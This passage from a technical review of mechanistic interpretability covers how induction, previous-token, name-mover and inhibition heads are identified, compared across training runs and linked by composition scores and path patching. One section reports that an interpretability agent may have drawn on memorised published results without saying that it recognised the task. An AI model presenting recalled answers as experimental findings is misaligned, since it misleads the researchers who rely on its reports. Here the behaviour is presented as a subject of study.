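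*Detection Without Suppression*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has more direct evidence about inhibition heads. It reports that they eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as name movers, but have no large measurable effect during the dip. At that stage, a simple classifier could identify repeated names from the model's activations with 99% accuracy. But it reached about 89% even when the model's weights were still random, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model had learned.

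This is probably an earlier version of Dahiya and Blondin's research. Both studies disrupted the information at the second mention of the repeated name in Pythia-160m, with almost identical effects. The disruption raised the logit difference by 0.94 in one study and 0.953 in the other during the dip, and lowered it by 4.13 and 4.123 after recovery. Dahiya and Blondin also cite their own ICML 2026 workshop paper, which has a similar title. The match isn't certain, and the abstract gives the accuracy during the dip as 41%, not 31.7%. Still, it would be unwise to count the two as independent confirmation.

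Models other than Pythia show signs of the same order. In two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained, removing the later suppressing head had almost no effect at step 1,500, but lowered the logit difference by 1.9 and 1.5 at the end of training. OLMo 1B also preferred the wrong name early in training, with an accuracy of 43.7%. Dahiya and Blondin didn't trace the copying heads in these models, so the mechanism may differ.

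They also don't show why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once other heads have started promoting the wrong name, or the training text may reward copying sooner. An experiment could test this by holding back the copying heads during training, much as Wang and Murfet held back induction, and checking whether suppression still develops.

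## What finding one head type tells you about a new model

Nearly every language model has previous-token heads, so a new model very likely has them too, and finding a clear induction head makes this only slightly more certain. Identifying which previous-token head supplies the induction head is much harder, and attention patterns alone aren't enough to do it.

### How much an induction head changes the odds

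Xu screened six language models trained on natural text, with between 124 million and about 1 billion active parameters. All six have induction heads, and all six have at least one very selective previous-token head:

| Model | Strongest previous-token head | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124 million | 6.9 | 27,776 |
| Pythia 160M | 3.2 | 81,792 |
| Pythia 410M | 5.2 | 23,634 |
| Pythia 1B | 3.5 | 98 million |
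| OLMo 1B | 11.10 | 10,477 |
| OLMoE | 8.10 | 5,178 |

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed 36 Pythia models through training, with nine runs at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Strong attention to the previous token appeared at about the same time in all the runs, after roughly 1,000 steps or 2 billion tokens. The evidence is consistent, but it is narrower than the number of models suggests because most of these models belong to one family and were trained on the same text.

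The two types also occur together in the smallest models that can have both. In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that induction heads reliably appear in two-layer, attention-only models, with previous-token heads in the layer before, and that there is often just one of each.

A made-up population of 1,000 models shows what this means for inference:

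| | Induction head | No induction head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 890 | 60 | 950 |
| No previous-token head | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Before looking at a model, the chance that it has a previous-token head is 95%. Bayes' rule gives the chance after finding an induction head:

P(previous-token | induction) = P(induction | previous-token) × P(previous-token) ÷ P(induction)

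= 0.937 × 0.95 ÷ 0.895 ≈ 99.4%

The discovery adds 4.4 percentage points. No evidence could have added more than 5, because the starting figure was already so high.

Inferring an induction head from a previous-token head depends on a different cell of the table, the number of models with a previous-token head but no induction head. In this population, the chance of an induction head is 89.5% before we find a previous-token head and 93.7% (890 out of 950) afterward. If we add 240 checkpoints from early in training that have previous-token heads but no induction heads yet, the chance of an induction head given a previous-token head falls to about 75%, while the chance of a previous-token head given an induction head stays at 99.4%. Models with previous-token heads but no induction heads do exist. For example, a one-layer model can have a previous-token head, and the models that Aoyama and colleagues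 trained on very short texts never developed induction heads.

Knowing that a model lacks a previous-token head would be more informative than knowing that it has one. Only 5 of the 50 models without a previous-token head have an induction head, so the chance of finding an induction head drops from 89.5% to 10%. But it is hard to be sure that a model has no previous-token heads, since several weak ones can do the job of a strong one.

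There is no comparable base rate for name movers and inhibition heads. Researchers have traced that connection mainly in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and mostly in models they already knew could do IOI. Name movers can also copy names without any inhibition, so finding one is weaker evidence of inhibition heads than finding an induction head is of previous-token heads.

### Which head could be the supplier?

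Knowing that a supplier exists tells you little about which head it is. Even with Xu's strict threshold, each of the three larger models has eight or nine candidates.

Results from another model don't help much either. Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the head with the same number to do the same job after retraining. The layer is more meaningful, but it also varied in Trott's experiment. The strongest previous-token attention was in layer 3 in some runs of the 14-million-parameter Pythia and in layer 4 in others. Trott also lists a shared "relational" structure as one way for circuits in two models to correspond, and writes that induction heads have this in common by definition. If the definition includes the partner previous-token head, anyone who has identified an induction head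 has already found its partner. Under the behavioural definition of Olsson and colleagues, the partner still has to be shown.

The order of the layers gives a quick first test, because a head can only use what earlier layers have written. Xu lists the induction heads of three models and the four strongest previous-token heads of each:

| Model | Induction heads | Previous-token heads, strongest first | Possible pairs |
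|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.4, 7.0, 7.1 | 3.5, 6.3, 3.6, 1.3 | 11 of 12 |
| OLMo 1B | 2.11, 4.12, 12.8 | 11.10, 0.5, 1.2, 0.6 | 10 of 12 |
| OLMoE | 5.10, 7.0, 9.8, 12.14 | 8.10, 0.1, 6.6, 8.13 | 11 of 16 |

In Pythia 1B, the only impossible pair is head 6.3 with head 4.4. In OLMo, the two impossible pairs are its strongest previous-token head, 11.10, with each of its main induction heads, 2.11 and 4.12. Head 11.10 could provide input to 12.8, but removing 12.8 along with 2.11 and 4.12 lowers accuracy no more than removing those two alone.

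Layer order rules out five pairs in OLMoE. Previous-token heads 8.10 and 8.13 are in a later layer than induction heads 5.10 and 7.0, and 6.6 is in a later layer than 5.10. Of the four previous-token heads Xu lists, only 0.1 could feed 5.10, which makes that pair a good candidate for path patching. It isn't the only candidate, because OLMoE has four other previous-token heads that score above the threshold but aren't on Xu's list.

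Altogether, 32 of the 40 pairs remain possible. All three models have 16 layers, and two heads placed at random in such a model would be in the right order about 47% of the time. The listed pairs are in the right order more often because previous-token heads tend to be in early layers. But an early head comes before almost every other head, so passing the test is weak evidence of a connection.

### Why an attention pattern is an unreliable label

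The lists above depend on Xu's choice of threshold. Xu set the threshold for induction heads at 50 based on an ablation experiment on Pythia 410M, then applied it to the other models. A later check supported it in OLMoE, where any threshold between 30 and 50 selects the same four heads. In Pythia 1B, however, the number of induction heads rises from 3 at a threshold of 50 to 6 at 30 and 11 at 10.

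Xu concludes that the full circuit in Pythia 1B has about six heads, because accuracy is 0.25% after removing three and 0.05% after removing six. On 2,000 test sequences, that is five right answers versus one, so we can't tell from the ablation whether the extra three heads belong to the circuit.

Many more heads qualify under a threshold based on chance. Xu measured each head's attention to randomly chosen positions, and counted the heads whose induction score exceeded 99% of these chance scores. About 33 heads passed in Pythia 1B, 12 in OLMo and 70 in OLMoE, compared with 3, 3 and 4 at a threshold of 50. Xu recommends a loose threshold of 2 for choosing which heads to study further, and 50 for claims about circuit membership.

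*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) ranks heads by induction score, then ablates more and more of them from the top down instead of using a fixed threshold. This shows how the damage grows with the number of heads ablated, which is more informative than a single count. The random controls come from outside the top 300, which keeps weaker induction heads out of the comparison.

A head's label can also depend on the text and the position. Tigges and colleagues classified head 2.6 in Pythia-160m as a previous-token head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that, on 150 examples of ordinary text, this head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, Xu tested nine previous-token heads at five positions, and only seven kept their label at all five.

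The choice of measure matters too. Trott tried dividing a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, which changed the results about where previous-token heads appear but not when they appear.

Many heads also have more than one role. OLMo's head 12.8 counts as an induction head, and Xu also lists it among the model's top five candidates for name movers and for the greater-than task. OLMoE's head 12.14 is an induction head and the top name-mover candidate. Removing either head tests both labels at once. In Pythia 1B, head 4.1 passes Xu's basic threshold of 30 in four categories, scoring 1,433 for attention to the first token, 73 for the previous token, 70 for the current token and 39 for the tokens just before.

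*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found a significant but noisy correlation between heads' attention scores and their causal scores, which measure how much each head contributes to copying. Each model also had a few heads that copied both individual tokens and whole concepts.

Attention to the first token makes all this worse, because it is the largest score for most heads in the three larger models. Two obvious remedies have problems of their own:

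- Leaving out all the heads that attend mainly to the first token can discard the ones that matter. When Xu did this for the variable-binding task, the selection improved in Pythia. In OLMo, removing the original five candidates lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, but removing the five chosen after filtering lowered it by less than one.
- Ignoring the first token and rescaling the remaining attention, as Haklay and colleagues do, can make a weak pattern look strong. A head with 99% of its attention on the first token and 1% on the previous token would become a perfect previous-token head.

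It is safer to score every head for each pattern separately, whatever its largest score is. In Pythia 410M, this approach found 11 induction heads, and removing them all reduced induction accuracy to zero. Only 3 of the 11 ranked in the top 30 on Xu's general measure of specialisation.

### The same task in six training runs

Even a correct label may apply to only one training run. Xu trained the same model six times, changing only the random seed. The model had 51 million parameters and 8 layers, with 16 heads per layer. The training data mixed simple stories with texts that contain a secret code and, later, a prompt for it. The code was always one of 512 tokens. All six models learned to retrieve it.

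To find the responsible heads, Xu looked for heads whose output became much more varied as the model learned the task:

| Run | Selected heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.14, 0.15 |
| 2 | 6.1, 6.10, 7.9, 7.15 |
| 3 | 6.2, 6.5, 6.6, 6.7, 7.13 |
| 4 | 5.10, 6.2, 6.4, 7.6, 7.13 |
| 5 | 5.5, 6.5, 6.11, 7.2, 7.4, 7.13 |
| 6 | 5.7, 5.14, 5.15, 7.0, 7.5 |

Some numbers recur, but no more often than expected by chance. Choosing this many heads at random from layers 5 to 7 would produce about five matches between pairs of runs, and the table contains five.

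In run 1, removing the four selected heads lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer made no difference. The circuit was redundant, since removing any one of the four left accuracy at 60% or higher. Removing run 2's heads from run 1 had no effect.

The reverse experiment is less clear. Removing run 2's own heads lowered its accuracy from 53% to 27%, but removing the heads with the same numbers as run 1's four lowered it to 25%. Xu concludes that both runs use those four heads. This would be a remarkable coincidence, because there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16 and the numbering is arbitrary. General damage to the first layer is a more likely explanation. Xu's random controls for run 2 came only from layers 6 and 7, so they can't rule that out.

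The most important difference is whether the heads can use the output of earlier heads. Run 1 retrieves the code with heads in the first layer, so there are no earlier heads. This is probably feasible because the codes come from a set of only 512 tokens, and a head can learn to attend to any of them. The heads that Xu selected in run 2 are in the last two layers and could depend on many earlier heads, though Xu didn't trace any connections. Two runs of the same model may therefore differ both in which heads perform a task and in whether those heads depend on earlier ones.

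The task is easier than induction with arbitrary tokens, which a first-layer head can't do in a standard transformer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that induction heads can work without information from an earlier layer. But it does show that you can't use a list of head numbers from one run to find the corresponding heads in another.

### Looking for partners in the weights

The composition score that Elhage and colleagues proposed can rank all possible pairs of heads without running the model. Number the earlier head 1 and the later head 2. For key composition, the score is

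‖Q₂ᵀK₂ · O₁V₁‖ ÷ (‖Q₂ᵀK₂‖ × ‖O₁V₁‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Query composition uses K₂ᵀQ₂ in place of Q₂ᵀK₂, and value composition uses O₂V₂.

If each head used only a single direction, the score would be the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction head 1 writes and the direction head 2 reads. It would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for perpendicular directions. But each head in GPT-2 small works in 64 dimensions. If all 64 directions are equally strong, and one matches perfectly while the rest align no better than chance, the score rises only from the chance level of about 0.036 to 0.039. A connection that carries a simple signal, such as which of two names to avoid, can therefore barely raise the score for the whole head.

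This helps explain why Merullo and colleagues had more success after splitting heads into single-direction components. For most of the inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, deleting the highest-scoring component while the model ran weakened name mover 9.9's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%. The exception was head 7.3, whose component had little effect by itself. The team also recovered much of the IOI circuit from the weights, starting from one component of inhibition head 7.9.

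The researchers also found strong connections in the weights that path patching on IOI had not found. The strongest connection into head 9.9's query and key matrices came from head 8.3, which isn't in the IOI circuit. Head 8.3 failed the test for copying names, and deleting its main component changed 9.9's preference between the names by less than 0.01. On ordinary text, 8.3 seemed to attend to words that could plausibly come next. When the researchers amplified 8.3's signal, 9.9's attention to those words rose from 9% to 12% on average, but not consistently.

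A high score therefore means that one head could influence another, while path patching measures whether it does so on a particular task, so the two methods can disagree without either being wrong. They can also disagree because the score misses a real connection, as it did for previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. So far the comparison covers only a few known connections, too few to estimate how often a high score would mislead someone studying a new model.

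Another problem is that many new models use rotary encoding, which makes the product of the query and key matrices depend on the distance between two tokens, so there is no single matrix to score. Merullo and colleagues suggest scoring the query and key matrices separately but didn't try it. The score for value composition still works because it doesn't involve either matrix.

### What automated searches can miss or recite

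Path-patching every connection takes a long time in a large model, so researchers have developed faster approximations. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a signal from how sensitive the output is to small changes:

estimated effect = (normal signal − replacement signal) · sensitivity

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that this method fails to recover all the inhibition heads of GPT-2 small when it discards about 94% of the model's connections. They explain that inhibition heads work together, so each one gets a low score by itself.

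An estimate based on small changes can also be wrong when an effect levels off. Suppose a name mover divides its attention between two names, and inhibition gives the correct name an advantage of 4 in attention score. The correct name then gets 98% of the attention. Without inhibition it would get 50%, a drop of 48 percentage points. But near 98%, attention changes little as the score changes, so extending the slope from there predicts a drop of only 7 points.

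Gu and colleagues therefore used the fast method only to discard the least promising connections, then applied a slower method called edge pruning, which learns which of the remaining connections to keep. This combination preserved all four inhibition heads:

| Method | Agreement with the published circuit | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 69.8% | 4 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 77.2% | 2,921 seconds |
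| Combination | 75.9% | 1,579 seconds |

The test covered only GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where earlier researchers had already found the inhibition heads. In a new model, nobody would have noticed that these heads were missing from the results.

AI agents that do interpretability research may have the opposite problem of already knowing the published answer. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025. The agent received a list of the heads in a circuit and ran experiments to find out what each one does. On six published circuits, its explanations agreed with those of human researchers fairly often.

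The team then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without any experiments. It listed the name movers, inhibition heads, previous-token heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads by layer and number. The list includes all 16 heads that Wang and colleagues published in these five classes. The only errors were two extra duplicate-token heads, one of which is actually a previous-token head. During its research, the agent had never mentioned recognising the task.

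To test whether the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed more and more random noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy dropped sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain its performance. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent remembered the answer or because the real pattern was still visible.

Success on GPT-2 small is therefore weak evidence that an agent would find the right heads in an unfamiliar model. The published head numbers would not apply there, but the published roles would still sound plausible, so an agent could assign them to the wrong heads.

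Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require a published circuit. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. In the IOI circuit, name mover 10.0 was more interchangeable with the other name movers than with other types of head. This check can test whether heads belong in the same group, but not whether one group provides input to another.

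### A procedure for a new model

Nobody has validated a complete procedure on many models, but the evidence supports working in roughly this order:

1. **Test the behaviour.** Measure induction on repeated random tokens and on ordinary text, or IOI with several sentence templates. Record both accuracy and the logit difference. This establishes that the model has the ability, but not how it works.

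2. **Score every head for every pattern.** Use several texts and positions, and keep the full ranking as well as the heads above a threshold. The result is a list of candidates. A high score doesn't prove that a head has the expected function, and a low one doesn't prove that it plays no part.

3. **Discard impossible pairs.** Layer order can rule out a pair with certainty but can't confirm one.

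4. **Rank the remaining pairs by composition score.** If possible, split the heads into components first. A high score is a reason to test a pair early. A low score is not a reason to drop it, especially for key composition or in a model with rotary encoding.

5. **Ablate the candidates, both one by one and in groups.** Use about ten matched-random controls. A much larger loss than in the controls shows that the heads matter for the task, but not which later heads use their output. A small loss is inconclusive, because other heads may compensate.

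6. **Path-patch individual connections.** For an induction head, patch each possible supplier into its keys and queries separately. For a name mover, patch the possible inhibition heads into its queries. Repeat this with the other suppliers switched off, to expose redundant ones. This is the step that can establish that one particular head supplies another, though only on the texts tested.

7. **Test whether the explanation is sufficient.** Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first tested whether an induction head's keys depend only on the previous-token head, while letting that head attend to any earlier token. This separates the question of which head is the supplier from the question of what it does. Scherlis tested the second part by replacing attention patterns with ideal ones. Perfect previous-token attention preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. A simple induction pattern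 preserved only about 65% of the induction head's, and matching two preceding tokens added another 10 points. A poor result at this step means that something is missing, but not what.

8. **Repeat the analysis on another training run.** Head numbers won't match, so compare what the heads do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads from different runs by their attention on the same text, because attention between tokens is directly comparable even when the internal representations differ. If the same types of head are connected in the same way in several runs, the connection is probably typical of that architecture and training data. Extending the claim to other model families requires testing those too.
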